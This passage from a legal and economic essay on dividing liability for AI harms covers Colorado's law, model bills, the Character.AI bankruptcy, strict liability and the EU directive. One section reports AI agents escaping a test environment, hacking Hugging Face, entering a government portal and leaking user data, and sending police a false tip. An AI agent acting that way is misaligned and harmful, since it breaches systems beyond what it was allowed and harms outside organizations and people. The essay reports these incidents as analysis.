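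A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. If the employer had bought a tool for scheduling shifts and used it to choose whom to dismiss, the developer would owe nothing under these rules. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a developer that advertises a tool for hiring can't escape liability by describing it as a scheduling tool in the manual.

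The act has a broader exemption for general-purpose chatbots. It does not cover a chatbot if nobody offers or intends it for important decisions and its usage policy prohibits using its output in them. Most frontier developers could meet those conditions for their consumer products, but not for a model they sell as a component of a hiring system.

The Colorado General Assembly also voided certain indemnity clauses. A developer can't make an employer pay for the developer's own part in the discrimination, or vice versa. The ban doesn't protect an employer that used the system in an unintended way, provided the developer had supplied the documentation the act requires, including the system's known limitations and risks. Both sides may still buy insurance. The ban limits who can shift a loss by contract, but it doesn't help an applicant whose employer can't pay.

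### The model bill's joint liability

The Future of Life Institute would solve that problem by making every responsible firm jointly liable for harm from a defective frontier model. This would include the developer, the deployer and a business that fine-tunes the model for resale. Each firm's conduct would still have to be a proximate cause of the harm. In the pharmacy case, the customer could collect the fine-tuner's $200,000 from the developer or the pharmacy chain.

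The bill lists four factors for dividing the cost among the defendants:

- how far each one's contribution to the model or its deployment caused the harm
- how far its decisions contributed to the defect
- what access it had to information about the model's behavior and risks
- how close its actions were to the harm, in time and in function

The third factor would usually raise a developer's share and the fourth would lower it. None of the factors directly measures how blameworthy the firm was. A developer that forgot a dosing test and one that skipped it to save money would have contributed equally to the defect, so a court following only these factors might give them the same share. American juries can already treat the developer that skipped the test more severely, and the bill would be better if it required courts to do the same.

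It also doesn't say who absorbs a bankrupt firm's share in the end. A defendant that has paid may seek contribution from the others according to how much of the harm each one caused. Read literally, that rule would limit a developer that had paid the whole $900,000 to recovering $400,000 from the chain, based on the jury's percentages, and leave it bearing $500,000 instead of $385,700. A court could avoid this result by dividing the missing share between the developer and the chain, as English and German courts would.

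The model bill's ban on indemnity clauses protects firms further down the chain. Nobody could agree to cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill, whether before or after the harm, but a developer could still agree to cover a deployer's. Colorado's ban applies in both directions. The model bill's one-way ban makes more sense when the deployer is a small pharmacy than when it is a technology company as large as the developer and able to judge the risk.

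### The Character.AI bankruptcy

A defendant can quickly lose the ability to pay. Investors valued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, at $1 billion in 2023. On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court process for reorganizing or selling a company that can't pay its debts. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

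The families' lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and had spent $56.1 million on computing since January. To save money, it had switched from developing its own models to training downloadable ones further. A company like this could fail before a victim's case reached trial even if nobody else had sued it.

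Character.ai's bankruptcy sale may leave little for people with injury claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reports a winning bid of more than $32 million for the app, its models and the brand, and another $20 million from Disney, mainly for a license to some of Character.ai's technology. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are usually paid before injury claims, unless the company's insurance covers those claims.

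The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge approves those terms at hearings scheduled for December 7 and 8, the new owner can keep running the app, and claims over earlier injuries will apply to the sale proceeds rather than to the new owner.

Anyone with an unpaid claim would therefore seek payment from Google. Megan Garcia, who brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* over her son's suicide, had sued Google alongside Character.AI and its two founders. The founders had previously worked on conversational AI at Google. In August 2024, Google rehired them and licensed Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

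In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component of the app. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology and intellectual property to the app's design (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, 2025). The judge also found it plausible that Google knew the product was defective and had helped Character.AI distribute it. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* cautions that the judge could not yet consider evidence from Google about later safety improvements, which might have changed the result.

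Google told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it "did not create, design, or manage" Character.AI's app or any part of it. *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*, from TechSpot, reports that Google also said it had only a license and no ownership stake. The January 2026 settlements, which included Garcia's case, left that dispute undecided. Their terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell how the two companies divided the payment or whether Character.AI has paid its part.

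Suppose another family now sued both companies and proved a $10 million loss, and a jury put 80% of the fault on Character.AI, 20% on Google and none on the child. The bankruptcy would pause the claim against Character.AI, but usually not the one against Google. Under joint liability, Google would owe the whole $10 million. Under several liability, it would owe $2 million, and the family would have to claim the other $8 million from Character.AI in bankruptcy. If that claim paid 10 cents on the dollar, the family would receive $2.8 million in all.

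The settled cases came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). In Florida, Colorado and Texas, a defendant found 20% at fault for negligence generally owes only 20% of the damages. New York usually applies the same rule to non-economic losses if the defendant's share of fault is 50% or less, but can make that defendant pay all the economic losses. Economic losses are often small when a child dies, because the child had no earnings to replace. A family in any of the four states could therefore win against both companies and still lose most of its award if Character.AI went bankrupt.

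## Strict liability as the main alternative to grading fault

Grading fault would matter much less if developers were strictly liable. They would pay only for harm caused by a defect under product liability, but for any harm under the stricter rule for dangerous activities. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the animal hurts someone, even if the owner took precautions.

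Suppose the medicines assistant recommends a correct dose, and the customer has an allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted. A claim based on a defect would fail, because nothing was wrong with the assistant. If the law treated the developer like the tiger's owner, the developer might have to pay.

### Where fault returns

Liability for a defect is strictest when one unit differs from its design, as a cracked bottle does. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so claims about models will nearly always concern the design. Many American courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk, which is close to applying Hand's formula to the product instead of its maker. A customer who argues that the model needed a dose filter would call the same experts and cite the same figures as in a negligence case. Courts in some states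 ask instead whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect, a test that a developer can fail even if nobody could have built a safer model.

The victim's carelessness still counts too, because most American states apply comparative negligence to product liability cases.

Fault also matters when defendants divide the damages. In a 1978 California Supreme Court case, a shopping cart broke and injured a customer's foot. The jury held the cart's maker strictly liable and found that the supermarket had also been negligent. It assigned 20% of the responsibility to the maker and 80% to the supermarket, and the court upheld that division.

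A developer held strictly liable, as a tiger's owner is for injuries the tiger causes, couldn't avoid liability by arguing that its model was reasonably designed. In many states, it could still ask for a smaller award if the injured customer was careless, or seek contribution from a business that used the model, such as a pharmacy chain that had ignored complaints about it.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

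The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software however the customer gets it, so a developer can't avoid the directive by hosting its model instead of distributing copies. Products placed on the market before December 9, 2026 stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, such as a model inside another firm's app. A firm that sells a product under its own name counts as its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. A distributor can be liable if it fails to identify any of these firms within a month of being asked. A customer in Lyon could therefore sue the pharmacy chain without pursuing an American developer.

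A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use it and how any ability to keep learning after its release affects it. The test looks stricter than the American comparison of designs, but national courts may narrow the gap. In a 2009 airbag case decided under the old rules, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked what safer design had been feasible.

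The Directive's recitals exclude information, so a developer might argue that a wrong dose is not covered. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The argument is weaker for a medicines assistant, because the software that generates the advice is itself a product.

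The Directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only people, not companies, can claim. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, so someone cheated by an AI sales assistant would have to rely on national law.

A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that:

- it never released the product for sale or use
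- the defect probably arose later, unless it came from software or updates the manufacturer still controlled
- the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement
- scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect

A component's maker also has a defense if the fault lay in the design of the finished product.

The defense about scientific knowledge brings back part of the negligence question, but with a stricter standard. In 1997 the Court of Justice held that the defense depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of industry custom. The developer whose model failed only when a customer mixed two languages was probably not negligent, but it would probably be liable under the Directive because a known kind of test would have revealed the flaw.

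Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, although the Directive gives them rights to evidence. Courts will presume a defect if a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. Claimants would still have had to prove a breach of duty, such as a provider's failure to meet certain requirements of the AI Act. Courts would then have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output if it had probably influenced that output and the output had caused the damage, though the defendant could have rebutted the presumption. The proposal would have helped companies as well as people bring claims, including for losses such as discrimination.

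In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. The Commission was also trying to cut regulation, and critics had said the proposal duplicated the revised Product Liability Directive and added to the AI Act's burdens. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, blamed lobbying by technology companies. For losses outside the Product Liability Directive, victims now depend on 27 national laws with different rules about proof.

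### When the developer's own agents break in

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents running inside the companies had interfered with outside organizations. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents at 700, while *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) puts it at about 1,200. According to LawAI, OpenAI has also admitted that its agents entered a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. Kahn reports that an Anthropic agent partly filled in American visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police treated as spam.

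The developer filled every role in these cases, so no outside user, fine-tuner or deployer can share the fault. A victim with weak security might receive a smaller award, but otherwise the dispute is about whether the developer was careless at all.

Existing law fits such a claim badly. Hugging Face's losses were probably financial, and negligence law imposes only a narrow duty of care for financial losses. American product liability usually requires a sale or distribution, and the EU Directive doesn't protect companies. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the main American hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless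 prefers existing liability law to new rules.

### Four American proposals

Two of the proposals respond directly to agents. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, the day after a Senate hearing on the hacking. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley had described it as making companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. 葉 reports a test for developers that is easier to meet than recklessness. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

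The Hawley-Murphy bill would therefore still base liability mainly on fault. It would make developers criminally liable for ordinary negligence, which is unusual. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Hugging Face would be an example of such a third party.

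The *AI LEAD Act*, Durbin and Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, is broader and older. It would let a claimant win by proving careless design, careless warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it "exercised all possible care". The harms covered include financial loss and emotional distress.

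The bill's claim for careless design usually requires a reasonable alternative design, but the bill doesn't define a defect for the strict claim. If courts used the same test for both, the strict claim would add little. The bill assesses designs and defects at the time of sale or distribution, so an agent that never left the company might not be covered. It defines substantial modification as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the product's purpose, function or design. Fine-tuning through the developer's own service would rarely qualify.

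The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, requires a defect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* does not. It would make frontier developers liable for any catastrophic harm their models cause, meaning at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths
- 500 people with substantial injuries or illness
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
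- more than $1 billion in property damage

Separate deaths and injuries count together if one developer's models caused them within 12 months. A chatbot that contributed to 100 suicides in a year could qualify, although most people would not consider that a single catastrophe. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, a figure left in brackets for legislators to change. The developer in the earlier fine-tuning example used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below this threshold.

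Independent deployers and users would owe nothing under the catastrophic harm bill, though other laws would still apply to them. Like the Institute's other bill, it would divide the cost among developers by how much each contributed to the harm, not by how careless each was.

| Proposal | What makes a developer liable | Must the claimant prove carelessness? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Only for design and warnings | Introduced September 2025 |
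| CLAIM Act | Harm caused by its agent | No | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Missing safeguards on an agent it should have known could hack | Yes | Announced October 2026 |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Catastrophic harm caused by its frontier model | No | Model bill for states |

### Weil's argument for strict liability

Weil's case for strict liability, which Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes, can be set out in five steps:

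1. A frontier model can injure outsiders even if its developer takes every reasonable precaution, because some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent".
2. Negligence law asks which extra precautions the developer should have taken. It does not ask whether the developer should have released the model at all.
3. The developer therefore profits from a release while other people bear the remaining risk, so it releases too much.
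4. Strict liability makes the developer pay for that risk, and it will then release a model only if the benefits it collects exceed the expected harm.
5. If the public gains benefits that the developer can't charge for, the government should subsidize them instead of leaving victims unpaid.

Suppose a careful release would earn the developer $50 million but cause $80 million of expected harm. The developer will go ahead if negligence law ignores the decision to release, but not under strict liability. Now suppose the model would also give other people $60 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for. The release would be worth $30 million to society, but strict liability would still prevent it unless a subsidy covered the developer's loss.

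### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can cover a developer's decision to release a model. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A British judge said in 1951 that if a cricket ground can't be used without substantial risk to others, nobody should play cricket there. Courts do decline to review some choices, such as a truck driver's decision to take a longer, prettier route, but Ramakrishnan sees no social custom that similarly excuses releasing a dangerous AI. He found no case in which a developer had defended a model's dangerous behavior as impossible to predict or prevent; developers say instead that they took reasonable care.

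He is right about the law, but Weil's concern still applies in practice. A drug that is too harmful for anyone to use is an easy case, but a frontier model helps millions of people, and a jury would have to weigh those benefits against a risk that experts can't agree on. Many juries would probably look for a missing precaution instead.

Misuse is a stronger objection to a general rule of strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet and empties it, and a university that carelessly fine-tunes a good model to diagnose rare diseases. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm in both cases. Courts have refused to hold makers of non-defective components strictly liable when another firm builds those components into a dangerous product, partly because they doubted that the makers could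 insure against it. Liability for a model with so many uses would be even harder to insure.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that subsidies would fix the problem of uncaptured benefits. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used a correct answer about medicines for self-harm, a general grant would not stop it from making its model refuse too many questions about them. The government would have to reward particular kinds of answers, which would take expertise it may not have. This is his best argument, because a developer's tax credit does not help a parent whose question about a child's fever the model refuses to answer.

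A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. But courts usually apply strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Ramakrishnan also thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. Finding flaws in simple software is useful, carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid is dangerous, and many abilities lie in between. The catastrophic harm bill partly avoids this problem by basing liability on the result, though developers would learn only afterwards which releases it covered.

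His argument about bankruptcy is weaker. He describes a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion disaster, and three safety programs the developer might adopt. The last column shows each program's cost plus the most the developer could expect to pay in damages under strict liability.

| Program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
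| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic program. Under negligence, if courts required the advanced program, the developer would adopt it, spending $50 million to escape liability rather than face $60 million in costs. This supports Ramakrishnan. But Hand's formula would require the comprehensive program, because the additional $150 million in spending would prevent $800 million of expected harm. Under that standard, the developer would do better keeping the basic program and risking bankruptcy. In Ramakrishnan's example, negligence therefore improves on strict liability only if courts require less care than Hand's formula does.

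### Open models and the developer's own agents

Strict liability would be hardest on developers that publish their weights. A developer that sells access can raise its prices to cover the expected cost of injuries, but one that gives its model away earns nothing from the copies. Under the catastrophic harm bill, a developer that published its weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of the model within five years of release, even if someone else had removed the safeguards.

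Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) raises the question of who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it in the cloud and harms another company. A rule that always made the developer pay might end many free releases. Ramakrishnan notes that published models make the market less dependent on a few companies and let outsiders study safety. They can also help defenders find security flaws, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they do more good than harm, according to 葉. Kahn warns that strict liability might also push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for every pharmacy's mistakes might prefer to run the medicines assistant itself.

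These drawbacks are a good reason to reject strict liability for every harm a released model causes, but a weaker reason to reject it for catastrophes alone, because a developer should hesitate to publish a model that could kill hundreds of people and can't be recalled.

The objections to strict liability hardly apply to harm caused by a developer's own agents. Hugging Face received no service from the agents that attacked it, and making OpenAI pay would not discourage anyone from answering a parent's question or publishing a useful model. OpenAI chose the test, controlled the agents and held the records. Strict liability is easiest to justify in such a case, and a court would not have to grade the fault of an outside user.

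## How dividing the loss changes the care each party takes

A company that expects to pay for injuries has a financial reason to prevent them, and the size of its share affects how strong that reason is. Since the 1970s, economists have modeled how rules for dividing a loss change what people do before anyone is hurt. The models assume that each party compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it would save. This assumption fits a developer with a legal department better than an individual customer.

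### When everyone knows the standard

If the standard of care is clear, the way courts divide a loss makes little difference to how careful each party is. The economist John Brown set out the basic argument in 1973. Suppose a dose limit would cost the pharmacy chain $100,000 a year and prevent $1 million of injuries, even if customers are reasonably careful. Suppose also that everyone knows the law requires the limit. The chain installs it because the damages would cost far more. A careful chain owes nothing for the injuries that still occur, so its customers bear those losses and have good reason to read the packet.

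David Haddock and Christopher Curran showed in 1985 that comparative negligence can have the same effect. If the chain and its customers were all careless, injuries might cost $2 million a year. If a court put 30% of the fault on the customers, the chain would owe $1.4 million, still much more than the dose limit costs.

The argument holds even when a party's share of the fault is tiny. A chain with 4% of the fault would owe $80,000 and could save money by leaving the limit out. But its customers would then bear $1.92 million, which they could avoid by taking care. Once they did, the chain would be the only careless party and would owe all of the remaining loss.

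In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, Landes and Posner (1980) applied similar reasoning to cases with several wrongdoers. A firm that meets the standard of care pays nothing, so each firm has reason to meet it no matter how the law divides the loss among firms that don't.

Taken literally, these models predict that negligence cases would never arise, because nobody would be negligent. Real companies make mistakes, misjudge risks, and have to guess what a court will require.

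### When courts are hard to predict

Craswell and Calfee, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, point out that people often choose how to behave with only a rough idea of how a court will apply a word like "reasonable". A developer in that position might take more care than the law requires, to protect itself against a mistaken verdict. Or it might take less, because extra care would barely improve its chances in court.

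Suppose a developer faces a possible $10 million claim and must choose a basic, adequate or excessive testing program. The adequate program is best for society. If the developer loses, it pays the whole $10 million under simple negligence, but only half under comparative negligence, because the customer was equally careless. If courts are fairly accurate, the developer's chance of having to pay is 9% with the basic program, 3% with the adequate one and 0.5% with the excessive one. If courts are erratic, the chances are 6%, 4.2% and 3.5%. The table adds each program's cost to the damages the developer expects to pay.

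| Program | Cost | Accurate courts, pays all | Accurate courts, pays half | Erratic courts, pays all | Erratic courts, pays half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | $700,000 | **$400,000** |
| Adequate | $200,000 | $500,000 | **$350,000** | **$620,000** | $410,000 |
| Excessive | $350,000 | **$400,000** | $375,000 | $700,000 | $525,000 |

Paying half the loss corrects the developer's excessive caution when courts are accurate, but when courts are erratic, it leads a developer that would have tested adequately to test too little.

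Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen's 1986 argument for comparative negligence depends on the first effect. They reasoned that when courts can't measure care precisely, all-or-nothing rules lead people to take too much care, and that sharing the loss brings both sides closer to the right amount. Bar-Gill (2001), in *Does Uncertainty Call for Comparative Negligence?*, concluded that this is not true in general. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Uneasy Case for Comparative Negligence*, ran numerical simulations in which other rules could do better.

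Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also question a second argument, that comparative negligence works well when parties differ in ways courts can't see. On this argument, a fine-tuner for which testing is unusually expensive can skip the test and pay its share of any damages, while firms that can test cheaply do so. They answer that every negligence rule sorts people this way.

*Relative Fault and Efficient Negligence* offers a narrower defense of comparative negligence. If courts set the standard of care too high, comparative negligence leads parties to fall short of it only when that is better for society, and dividing the loss by relative fault does this best. The same holds for contribution among several wrongdoers. If the standard is too low, all negligence rules perform alike.

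Nobody yet knows whether courts will demand too much care from AI developers or too little. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard than individuals. A developer that expects such treatment might add a margin of safety, and comparative negligence would then be more useful. But fairness is a stronger reason to reduce a careless customer's award than the effect on anyone's behavior.

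### One loss among three firms

Dividing a loss can cause a more basic problem when liability doesn't depend on whether each firm was careful. Suppose the developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer could each take a precaution costing $400,000 a year. Each would prevent $900,000 of injuries, and together they would reduce the expected loss from $2.7 million to zero, so all three are worth taking. The table shows what one firm pays under strict liability with equal shares and under negligence with a clear standard.

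| The other two firms | Rule | Firm's cost without the precaution | Firm's cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | Strict liability | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Both careful | Negligence | $900,000 | $400,000 |
| Both careless | Strict liability | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both careless | Negligence | $900,000 | $400,000 |

Under strict liability, each firm pays the full cost of its precaution but receives only a third of the saving. Each firm does better by omitting the precaution whatever the others do, so none of the three takes it. Economists call this dilution. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution avoids all liability, which is worth far more than $400,000.

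Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, show the same effect when firms can vary how much they spend. If C is what the firms spend on safety in total, p(C) is the probability of harm, X is the loss and p′(C) is the change in probability from one more dollar, society wants them to spend until

−p′(C) × X = 1

At that point, the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. But two firms that each pay half the loss stop at

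−p′(C) × X = 2

If two firms split the loss equally, each stops spending on precautions when another dollar would prevent only two dollars of harm, because it saves only half of the harm it prevents. With three equal shares, each firm would stop at three dollars.

Strict liability doesn't have this problem when one company fills every role, as OpenAI did when its own agents broke into other organizations.

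A due-care threshold works only if careless firms can't shift part of their loss onto careful ones. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, consider two firms that dump waste at a landfill, each liable only for a share of the damage in proportion to its waste. If only one firm is careful, the careless firm pays only part of the damage it adds, and the victim can't collect the rest from anyone. The careless firm may therefore find it profitable to dump too much. Joint liability prevents this by making the careless firm pay for all the additional damage.

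American several liability usually avoids the problem in another way. Juries divide the loss by fault, so a careful developer bears none of it and a deployer that was the only careless party bears all of it. But the problem would return if a court assigned the developer a share merely because its model contributed to the harm. It would also return if the court couldn't tell whether the deployer had been careful, because taking the precaution would not then free the deployer from liability.

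### Precautions that replace or depend on each other

The three precautions above each prevented separate injuries. In practice, one firm's precaution may make another's unnecessary, or may be useless without it.

If one precaution is enough, as the pharmacy chain's dose limit nearly is, the firm that can take it most cheaply should do so, and requiring other firms to duplicate it wastes money. Buiten and colleagues suggest assigning liability to one kind of firm in advance. If another firm can prevent the harm more cheaply, the liable firm can pay it to accept the liability. This is a reasonable economic justification for an indemnity clause, provided both firms can bargain and pay.

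Other precautions depend on each other. Buiten and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs both working sensors and working software. Similarly, collecting customers' complaints about a medicines assistant prevents little harm if nobody corrects the model.

Suppose two firms must both take care to reduce the chance of a €1 million accident from 5% to 3%. Their joint care prevents €20,000 of expected harm. If they split any damages equally, each saves €10,000. A firm will therefore take care only if its precaution costs less than that and it expects the other to take care too. A developer that expects its deployers to ignore a new safety tool has little reason to build it. Buiten and colleagues would therefore let firms present proof of their care and make any firm without proof fully liable.

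Where courts can't verify who took care, they propose charging each firm for the whole increase in risk:

payment by each firm = (5% − 3%) ÷ 5% × €1,000,000 = €400,000

At a 5% chance of an accident, this costs each firm €20,000 in expectation, which equals the expected harm from its lack of care. The two payments total €800,000, less than the victim's loss. But if carelessness had raised the risk from 1% to 5%, each firm would owe €800,000. The total of €1.6 million would exceed the loss, so the court would in effect be awarding punitive damages.

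The formula is clever but hard for courts to apply because, as Buiten and colleagues acknowledge, judges would rarely know either probability. It could also make a careful firm pay €400,000 for its partner's carelessness, which most judges would find hard to accept. Requiring firms to keep proof of their precautions is more practical.

### When one firm has nothing to lose

A deployer with no assets has little to lose from a judgment under any liability rule. Whoever sets the rule must decide whether the developer should pay more when the deployer is insolvent.

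Suppose an insolvent startup deploys the assistant and takes no care. There is a 10% chance that a flaw will injure customers and cause a $10 million loss, and the developer could reduce that loss to $6 million by spending $300,000. If the developer is strictly liable for only half the loss, spending the money would reduce its expected damages by $200,000, so it won't. Under joint liability, the developer would also have to cover the startup's half, so the same spending would reduce its expected damages by $400,000 and it would spend the money.

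Suppose the developer is instead a fine-tuner with $5 million in assets that could achieve the same reduction for $100,000. Under joint liability, it would gain nothing from the precaution, because a $6 million judgment would bankrupt it just as a $10 million one would. If it owed only half the loss, the precaution would reduce its payment from $5 million to $3 million, saving $200,000 in expectation, so it would spend the $100,000.

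One firm's insolvency can lead another to behave as if it were insolvent too, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. Neither rule therefore always encourages more care than the other. Joint liability is better suited to a wealthy frontier developer than to a small fine-tuner, although none of the existing rules compared earlier distinguishes between them by wealth.

*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* explains that economists generally favor joint liability where one party can supervise the others, as a main contractor supervises subcontractors, but may prefer several liability where the parties act independently. A developer that hosts its customers' models resembles the main contractor more than a developer that has published its weights does.

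Joint liability can also cost firms more than several liability when verdicts are uncertain. Suppose a customer with a $1 million loss has a 50% chance of winning against the developer and an independent 50% chance against the chain, and the two would be equally at fault if both lost. Under several liability, each firm's expected payment is $250,000. Under joint liability, the customer collects everything by beating either one, which happens 75% of the time, so each firm's expected payment rises to $375,000. If both claims depended on the same evidence, so that the customer won both or neither, each firm's expected payment would be $250,000 under either rule. Claims against a developer and a deployer will often depend on different evidence, such as test records for one and software settings for the other.

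### A developer that counts on its customers

Safety regulation, like liability, can lead one firm to rely on another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets minimum safety levels for a developer and for a specialist, such as a fine-tuner or deployer, that adapts the developer's model.

The regulator announces the minimums first, and the two firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer then gives the model some level of safety, and the specialist adds more. Safer products earn more, but each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety and each firm's profit is

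profit = share of revenue × final safety − (safety the firm added)²

If they split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each firm adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a final safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and safety falls to 0.49. If the firms instead choose the split that maximizes their combined profit, the developer does half the work but takes about 88% of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49.

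Setting minimums for both firms works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must deliver 1, final safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. Both firms would have liked to promise that much effort without regulation, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise. Once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by cutting back. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

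They prove that some weak minimum for the specialist alone will backfire however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The effect grows with the developer's share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this sense.

The model concerns regulation and contains no accidents, victims or damages. A standard of care resembles one of the model's regulatory minimums only if firms expect courts to enforce it reliably. Still, the model illustrates a danger of holding only deployers to a standard, which is that a developer might leave them work it could have done itself.

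The size of the danger is uncertain. In the example, safety falls by only 2%. More importantly, the specialist in the model can add safety but never remove it, whereas fine-tuning often weakens an AI's refusals. If the model allowed for this, the case for regulating the specialist might be stronger, but the developer would also have a reason to make refusals that survive further training.

### Evidence from roads, hospitals and medical implants

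There is almost no evidence yet on how AI companies respond to shared liability. Studies from other fields help somewhat, but each field differs from AI in ways that affect the answer.

In a 1989 study of car accidents in California, the economist Michelle White found that comparative negligence gave drivers weaker incentives to avoid accidents than contributory negligence, the rule it replaced there in 1975. This supports the doubts about Cooter and Ulen's argument. Customers who use a medicines assistant seem less likely to become careless in the same way, since few of them know the rule and all of them want to avoid liver damage. Drivers also injure each other, while a customer who takes too much painkiller poses no danger to the developer. The study is therefore more relevant to users who may harm strangers than to patients who trust a bad answer.

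In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (2012), Daniel Carvell, Janet Currie and W. Bentley MacLeod compared accidental death rates across American states as states limited or abolished joint liability at different times. The reforms were associated with fewer deaths. In their model, the effect of joint liability depends on whether courts can observe each party's care and on how the parties' actions combine to cause the harm.

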